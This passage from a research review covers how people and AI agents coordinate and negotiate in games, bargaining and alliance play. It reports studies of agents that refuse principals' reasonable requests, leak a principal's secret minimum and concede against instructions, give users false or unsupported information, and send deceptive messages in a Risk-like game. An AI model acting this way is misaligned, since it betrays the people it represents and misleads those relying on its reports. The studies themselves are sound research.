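The evidence that models are rigid in games is older and comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the evidence of constant switching comes from models of 2024 and 2025. The maze results are encouraging, but they can't show that newer models have learned to take turns, because neither player had a favourite exit to give up. Current models can still be rigid in conversation. Opus 5, for example, turned down most suggestions from reliable sources. A developer who measures only how often a model gives in to mistaken users would count this rigidity as an improvement.

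## What changes when the partners can barely communicate

The language models in the tutoring and maze tests could give advice in words, but some partners, such as two drivers who meet on a narrow road, can't talk to each other. One partner can still show what it intends by acting first, as the NestRL agent did by holding an ingredient. If both have to act at once, each can only choose what it expects the other to choose.

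### Choosing what stands out

Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to everyone. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. People do better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100, even though the prize is the same for any match. In the table-carrying experiments, the table's starting angle made plan B stand out in a similar way.

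Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick any option, guess a partner's choice, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The score for each question is

$$m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j (n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

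Here *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of players and *n*ⱼ is the number who chose option *j*. The sum is the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. With five options, the score is about 1 if the players choose at random and 5 if they all choose the same option.

The main comparison pooled the answers of seven open-weight models. When the task was just to pick something, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When the task was to match a partner, they roughly kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Some of their choices there were odd:

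| Options | People mostly chose | Models tended to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | One of two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever option came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

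More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which was useless for matching a partner's choice because the researchers had shuffled the order.

A model can score well on this test and still not match a person's choice. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. The models scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88, but a person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would both get nothing.

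Mixing the two groups is a better test. People alone averaged a score of 1.85 for matching a partner in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. When Aharon and colleagues drew answers from people and GPT-oss-120B together, the score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Telling the model that it and its partner came from the city cut these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. Some of that improvement may have come from changing the description of the partner, which the standard prompt had called another language model. The hint could also mislead GPT-oss-120B, which often answered the year question with 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

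The models did better in a game where position suggested an answer. In the Bargaining Table, two players on a board each decide, without talking, which of them should get each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two people earned a combined 51 points over all the games. A person and a GPT-oss model earned 61, because the model behaved much like a program that gives each disc to the nearest player. A person and a program that claimed every disc for itself earned less than 30. The human choices came from recordings, so nobody could adjust to the model.

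### Two messages on a narrow road

In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds of the game of chicken in pairs, steering cars over the internet. Some drivers had only a very small vocabulary for communicating. The cars started at opposite ends of a one-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost three-quarters of their speed while off it. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything.

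Suppose a driver gets 10 points for going straight while the other swerves, and 6 for swerving. A driver who expects the other to go straight does best to swerve, and one who expects the other to swerve does best to go straight. If the same driver swerves every time, that driver gets 6 each time and the other gets 10. If they take turns, each averages 8. But one of them has to swerve first, without knowing whether the other will swerve next time.

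Half of the pairs could send "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" when the cars were in view of each other. Half drove palm-sized robot cars in a model landscape, and the rest drove virtual cars. Half also had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver didn't. These are the results for pairs without automatic steering:

| Cars | Messages | Rounds that ended in a crash | Rounds of turn-taking |
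| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual | No | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual | Yes | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Physical | No | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Physical | Yes | 10.7% | 24.7% |

The receiver of a "go ahead" message has good reason to believe it, because once the receiver speeds up, the sender does best to swerve as promised. But the message only settles who yields in the current round, and turn-taking depends on who will yield in the next one. Drivers of physical cars took turns much more often when they could send messages, but messages made little difference for drivers of virtual cars. Each condition had only 15 pairs, so one pair that alternated throughout would raise the turn-taking rate by almost 7 percentage points. In the statistical analysis, messages were also associated with slightly more crashes (p = 0.022), which Shirado and colleagues attribute partly to miscommunication.

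With automatic steering, nobody took turns, whether or not they had messages. Crashes became rare, so a driver could go straight every time and ignore what the other intended. Drivers also sent fewer messages. Drivers who swerved did so before the collision warning 38% of the time without automatic steering and 7% of the time with it. One participant wrote, "I let the autosteering system choose when to avoid the other vehicle."

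By the researchers' measure, purely self-interested driving rose from 19% to 67%, partly because the measure doesn't count an automatic swerve as a concession. With automatic steering, people lost the habit of taking turns but earned more. The AI here assisted each driver and was not a partner, but a partner that always gives way could have a similar effect, since people learned to block the merging car.

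### Telling a partner what to do, or why

The table-carrying robot needs only one sentence to say which way it plans to turn. Nikolaidis and colleagues extended their model of adaptation to include speech. A person who hears a command switches to the robot's plan with probability *c*, which they call compliance. The robot estimates compliance separately from the person's adaptability and decides at each step whether to push or speak. If the person resists both, the robot gives way.

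They compared three versions of the robot with 151 people online:

| What the robot could say | People who adopted its plan |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| A command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did better than silence (p < 0.001) and the claim to know best (p = 0.003). The difference between the other two groups, 60% and 79%, could be due to chance. Some people in the command group switched after a single silent disagreement, so the 100% includes people who never heard a command. Trust in the commanding robot was equivalent to trust in the silent one. The researchers couldn't establish this for the robot that claimed to know best.

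The table could turn only two ways, so people could infer the robot's plan as soon as it blocked them. Revealing the plan is therefore probably not why the command worked. People also learned from the command that the robot expected them to change, and some then came up with a reason themselves. One wrote, correctly, "It wanted to see the doorway."

The robot that claimed to know best gave people nothing they could check, and many didn't believe it. "He thinks that he knows better than me," one wrote. Nikolaidis and colleagues thought the robot's "I think" might have sounded unsure, so they had it say "I know the best way of doing the task" to 52 more people. Of these, 90% adopted the robot's plan, not significantly more than before, and several still doubted that it knew the best way.

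The experiment shows that a command works better than an unsupported claim to expertise. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe it as a comparison between telling people how to do a task and telling them why, but "I know the best way" isn't much of a reason. The robot could have said that its camera can't see the door under plan B, and they suggest testing something like this. Until someone does, the experiment is little evidence of how well real explanations work.

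A command could also make someone give way even though they had noticed a step in the robot's path.

### A program that announces its plans

Partners can talk to each other even when they must choose from a fixed list of phrases. The best-known early demonstration is *Cooperating with Machines* by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017; *Nature Communications*, 2018). The researchers wanted a program that could learn to cooperate with people within a few rounds, in games that its designers hadn't anticipated and in which the players' interests differed.

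They first compared 25 existing algorithms across many two-player games. Only one, S++, was among the best on every measure when playing other programs. It didn't reliably cooperate with people, though, and the researchers suspected that this was because it couldn't talk. They added messages and called the result S#. It works in a cycle:

1. Before the game starts, it computes a set of strategies, each with a simple character, such as taking turns or punishing a partner who breaks an agreement.
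2. It discards the strategies that can't earn as much per round as it currently thinks is achievable.
3. If its partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only the remaining strategies that fit the proposal. If none do, it ignores the proposal.
4. It picks one of these strategies, announces what it intends, and plays that way for several rounds.
5. It adjusts its target to what it has earned and starts again from step 2.

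S# could describe its plan because it had chosen it from a short list of recognisable ones. Most learning programs of the time had nothing inside them that corresponded to a plan a person would understand, so they couldn't do this.

In the main experiment, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game with each other and with S#. They didn't know whether their partner was a person. Some could send messages at the start of each round by choosing from 19 phrases. People didn't often cooperate with each other or with S# when they couldn't send messages. Both kinds of pair cooperated about twice as often when they could. S# used more threats and insults than people did and less praise, but many participants couldn't tell it from a human player.

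*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) reports that S# without speech cooperates substantially better with similar machines than with people, so two copies of S# needed the messages less. The language models in the focal-point study had the same advantage when paired with each other, since they could match on answers that few people would give.

### Free conversation with a chatbot

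Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people write whatever they liked. They had 234 students play the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the match had an 80% chance of continuing, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven matches and knew whether the partner was an AI or a person. The chatbot had no memory of earlier matches.

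| Partner | Chat | Participants | How often they cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Once, before each match | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation thus produced almost all of the effect. The payoffs help explain why a little talk can be enough. Suppose your partner will either cooperate until you defect and then defect for good, or defect throughout. With the first kind of partner, cooperating earns 150 points over an average match and defecting earns 105. With the second kind, cooperating until the partner defects earns 68 and defecting from the start earns 85. Cooperation is the better bet if you think there is more than a 27% chance that your partner is willing to cooperate. A message doesn't have to be fully believable to raise someone's estimate above that.

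The AI rarely defected first, so the partners had little to repair by talking again before later rounds. In every treatment, it opened with cooperation in about 90% of matches or more. In an earlier experiment with pairs of people, Dvorak and Fehrler found that chat before every round raised cooperation from 79% to 90%. However, players in that game saw a wrong signal about the other's move 10% of the time, which gave them more to discuss.

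Without chat, people often defected against an AI that was ready to cooperate. The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of it once people could talk. Cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI than with a person, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the gap was only 3 points in the last three matches. Talk may not be enough if the AI then plays badly or too generously. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that the penalty disappeared when language models acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

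People also seemed to play differently with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best explained people's choices. Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, while Grim Trigger cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
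| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim Trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Others | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

On these estimates, people who could talk every round tended to reciprocate with a person and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Unconditional cooperation would suit an agent trying to lead, because its partner would go along without checking. But people may have seemed unconditional mainly because they had so little to retaliate against. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays Tit-for-Tat behave identically until a player defects, and only about 16% of rounds in the two treatments where people chatted with the AI came after a defection. With chat every round, cooperation still broke down in 32% of matches with the AI, and the person defected first in 95% of those.

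The comparison between partners has other weaknesses. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but 40 seconds with another person, and the messages people sent each other had a median length of two words. The researchers ran the treatments without chat and with human partners in Birmingham, and the other two in Lancaster. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat, but it could explain some of the 8-point difference between partners.

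### Whether the sender keeps to it

A message can settle which plan the partners will try and who will yield. Whether the sender keeps their word depends on what they would gain by breaking it. In the table game, a broken promise earns nothing because the table doesn't move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who says "I'll cooperate" and is believed can defect and get 37 points instead of 30. An honest player and a dishonest one can send the same message, so the partner has to judge by the sender's record or the prospect of later rounds.

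In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises. Many also defected after several rounds of cooperation, which nearly always lowered their earnings. S# generally did neither, because its messages came from the plan it was about to follow. The researchers estimate that if people had been as honest and loyal as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#.

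Anwar and Georgalos find that players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if their partner did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. These figures mostly describe GPT-5.2, although Anwar and Georgalos attribute them to their participants. The figures combine people's messages with the chatbot's, and the paper's tables show that the chatbot made about 95% or more of these conditional promises and nearly all of the threats in chat before every round. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have been more reliable when it promised to cooperate than when it threatened to retaliate.

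An agent that doesn't carry out its threats may be pleasant to work with, but it will have trouble leading by commitment once people notice. Designers can't assume that a language model's words and actions will match as S#'s did, because a language model can describe a plan without having chosen one.

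## Negotiation when the partners' interests differ

Partners who share a goal lose equally when they settle on a worse plan, but when they want different agreements, the one who gives way does worse. In the mixed-motive game with payoffs of 3 and 2, the follower gets 2, which is more than nothing but less than the leader's 3. Each partner therefore has a reason to use commitment as a bargaining tactic, by convincing the other that it won't give way.

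Thomas Schelling explained in a 1956 essay on bargaining that a negotiator can benefit from giving up the freedom to accept less, because the other side can exploit that freedom. Suppose the owner of a used car will sell for $12,000 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $14,000. The buyer signs an agreement to give a friend $3,000 if she pays more than $12,500 for the car, and shows the owner the agreement. The penalty makes any higher price worse for her than walking away, and the owner knows this, so he can take $12,500 or lose the sale.

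Schelling saw a similar advantage in being unable to receive messages. Suppose two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. One texts that he is already at his favourite and that his phone is about to die. The other can't argue with him, so she can only join him or eat alone.

Like any commitment, these tactics fail if both sides use them. If the owner has also bound himself not to sell for less than $13,500, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

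Software seems well suited to this kind of commitment, because a developer can write a minimum price into a program and the other side can't change it by pleading. A language model that has the minimum only in its instructions is less firmly bound, because the other side can try to persuade it to accept less.

### Whose wishes the agent follows

An agent that negotiates for someone deals with two parties, and "deference" could describe how it treats either. The person it represents is its principal, and the party across the table is its counterpart. Obeying the principal and conceding to the counterpart are separate matters:

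| | Concedes to the counterpart | Holds out against the counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Follows its principal** | Takes a low offer because the owner wants a quick sale | Refuses offers below the owner's minimum |
| **Departs from its principal's wishes** | Takes an offer below the owner's minimum | Refuses offers the owner would gladly accept |

Li and Shi (2026) describe an agent that concedes against its principal's wishes in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. A car owner asks $15,000, sets a minimum of $12,000 and tells the agent not to reveal the minimum or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him. When he then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, the agent accepts and adds that the owner seems pretty motivated. Li and Shi trace this to the habit of helping whoever is speaking, which they also regard as the source of sycophancy.

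Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 tasks of this kind, each with three different prompts. Nine models failed their principals in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their principals' reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. These three models rarely leaked anything, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them the most loyal. Li and Shi also tried giving models a set of loyalty rules and training smaller models to imitate one that had the rules. Both methods traded leaks against needless refusals and didn't eliminate either. Li works for Pine AI, whose agents dispute bills on customers' behalf.

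An agent can also be tougher than its principal wants. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which both sides used the same model. One side's agent either had written instructions or could consult a simulated user as it bargained. Agents that could consult a user presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents with written instructions. One simulated user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

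This is Schelling's tactic without any real commitment. It was also only weakly related to the user's payout (r = 0.08). Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when agents could consult a user, but there was no gain when the user only gave answers like "I'll leave it to you".

Keeping the final say protects users only if the agent reports to them honestly. In 14.3% of the negotiations that involved a user, the agent gave its user false or unsupported information. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model played the user and another judged the transcripts, so the rates with real people could differ.

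### Models that divide resources between them

Language models can be too quick to follow a proposal and too slow to revise it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested pairs of models on dividing a pool of resources, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. No people took part. Each model had a budget and three private projects that needed different mixes of resources. The models could exchange up to five messages each, then chose their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases of any resource exceeded the pool, both got nothing for that round.

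Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games in every pairing. The researchers varied how far the models' interests conflicted. They used only problems that each model could solve alone when it saw both sets of projects, so the failures came from how the models worked together.

In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their exact joint allocation in 46.5% of rounds, which is sensible if that allocation is already the best one. But agents also repeated their previous allocation in 29.2% of the 339 rounds where they stayed within the supply and fell short of the best joint result. They almost never repeated an allocation after overbuying, so they seem to have changed plans that exceeded the supply but often kept plans that were only mediocre.

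Pairs were more likely to repeat a poor allocation when their interests were fully compatible (46.0%) than when they conflicted most (28.3%), so tough bargaining doesn't seem to explain the repetition. Pairs also repeated poor allocations less often when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds (15.9% compared with 40.7%), probably because they had to discuss the plan again.

The same models sometimes followed a partner's proposal before either side had seen an outcome to judge it by. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent explicitly proposed what the other should take, usually in its first message. In the first round, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. About two-fifths of the proposals they followed led to less than the best joint result. Following a fifth of early proposals isn't excessive in itself, so the evidence that the models defer too much is weaker than the evidence that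 they get stuck. Over all rounds, Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of proposals and GPT-5 mini 21%. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar effect in price bargaining, where opening offers largely determined the final deals.

Pairs could have handled conflicting interests by taking turns getting the larger reward, but they did so throughout a game only 2.2% of the time. GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes.

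Yao and colleagues tested three ways to improve the agents' coordination. They tested the first two in 20 games each with the strongest conflict of interests, and the third in 120 games across all levels of conflict.

| Change | Pair | Rounds with overbuying | Rounds with the best joint result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to share project details first | Qwen and Sonnet | 28.7% → 17.5% | 20.7% → 28.8% |
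| Instruction to reason about the partner's goals | Qwen and Sonnet | Not given | 20.7% → 16.3% |
| Both sets of projects visible from the start | Qwen and GPT-5 mini | 12.3% → 8.1% | 52.9% → 50.0% |

Sharing project details helped, but telling the agents to think about their partner's goals seems to have made things worse. GPT-4 had benefited from predicting its partner's next move, but that partner was a program that simply alternated its moves. The researchers suspect that the extra reasoning in the resource game distracted agents from carrying out their own plans.

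Showing agents both sets of projects from the start raised the pair's earnings from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. But it also raised the rate at which pairs repeated a poor allocation, from 23.1% to 46.7%. With nothing left to find out, they settled on a plan early and didn't reconsider it. Agents still broke their agreements about as often as before. In some cases, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new purchase as if it had never made the proposal.

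### People who bargain directly with an AI

A person may bargain differently with a machine because it has no use for the money. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 people in Osaka, who bargained over 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

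If both players care only about points, the result can be worked out backwards from the last stage. There, the first player can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first player. That leaves 40 for the second player, worth 16 after one delay. So the first player can open by offering 16, because the second player does no better by refusing.

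People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People could not gain by rejecting 40, because even if they demanded and got all 100 points in the next stage, those points would be worth only 40. They still rejected about 14% of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half, close to the 15% they rejected from other people.

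GPT-5.4 made firm opening offers but poor counteroffers. It rejected 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of these cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it rejected. On average, it offered the person 58 or 59 points and kept points worth about 17.

In a third condition, the AI's earnings could go to a human participant. People then accepted 97.6% of its offers of less than half, compared with 86.0% when its points went to nobody (p < 0.001). Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't want to hurt another person by refusing. But the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have thought that the points they conceded could come back to them.

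In an online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. Models can be too generous. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* tests them in the ultimatum game, where one player makes a single offer and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, and finds that some models offered more than half. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares models with 216 people in a trading game and finds that the models traded conservatively and readily accepted offers.

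### Alliances in a conquest game

Negotiation is harder to judge when the players are rivals who need each other only temporarily. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game for studying this, based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent. They may agree not to attack each other, share information or promise troops, but nothing forces them to keep their word.

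Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI players. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with an AI in place of the person, once with a mix of six models and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | People | Mix of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
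| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops to an opponent, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder than AI. They walked away more often, made simpler deals and rarely promised to help an opponent. But Gemini accepted most offers unchanged and still won about as often as people did, so a player didn't have to haggle to do well.

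O'Neill and colleagues also describe people as significantly less reliable than the models, but the table supports this only for Gemini (p < 0.001). The gap between people and the mix of models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). A player can also keep all its agreements while hiding its real aim. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mix of models. The researchers couldn't measure deception by people in the same way.

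In a further test of the mixed models over 162 starting positions, an agent prompted to press for better terms accepted fewer offers outright and won 30.9% of games instead of 22.2% (p = 0.024). Prompting it to deceive when necessary raised its wins to 32.7% (p = 0.017), but it kept fewer of its agreements. An agent that couldn't negotiate won 12.3%.

These gains came against other language models, which tend to accept what they are offered. Each game was also separate, so a player who betrayed an ally didn't have to face that ally in the next one. A company's purchasing agent that meets the same suppliers every month would have more to lose by betraying one of them.

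### Advisor, coach or delegate

People who use an AI in a negotiation must also decide how much of the negotiating to hand over to it. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, players could use the help or act alone, and nobody could see which option the others chose.

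Without AI, groups in an earlier study had achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain from trade. The last column shows how much more of it groups achieved with each kind of help:

| Kind of help | What the AI did | Would choose it again | Change in the group's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | Recommended a move that the player could change | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the move the player had planned | 15% | +2.6 points |
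| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Of the three kinds of help, only the delegate produced a significant gain before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.033), and that gain was not significant afterward (p = 0.10). The comparison group also came from a different experiment, so the evidence that people did best with the delegate, which few of them wanted, is only suggestive.

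The paper attributes the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they more often made the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only about 30% changed their planned offer. Players had little time to think, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took about 10 seconds to reply.

The figures for completed trades fit this explanation poorly. Trades that began with an AI-assisted offer produced about as much value in advisor games (3.20 per trade) as in delegate games (3.29), and the number of these trades was almost the same. The gap was larger for trades that began with an offer players made without help, which produced 2.68 per trade in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games.

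One person's decision to delegate may therefore have helped the others. Players who never used the delegate to make offers earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier study without AI, though this gain wasn't significant either (p = 0.054 before correction). They also earned slightly more than those who did use it, so there is no sign that the delegates exploited them. Perhaps the delegates' better offers left everyone with better trades to make. But players chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may simply have been better traders. Players who didn't use the advisor didn't gain, although they should have if good AI offers helped everyone.

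### A proposal from neither side

An AI can also lead without representing either party. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one condition, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

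The timing matters because, until the price is settled, each side can use what it learns about the other to get a better price. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline, since the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely reveal it, and they may find that the seller wants to finish quickly too. Neither side needs to bluff at this point, because neither can lose the deal they already have.

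Pairs adopted the AI's proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people had hardly ever thought to include. An older system that suggested improvements after the two sides had reached a deal led to a better deal in only 21 of 163 cases, but it required them to reopen the negotiation themselves.

People who received a proposal were also more satisfied with the final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference may come from their second chance to improve the deal, which the other pairs didn't have. Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as evidence that the new deals left at least one side better off and neither worse off. Acceptance shows that both sides believed this, but people who readily accept a neutral party's suggestion might also accept one that does little for them.
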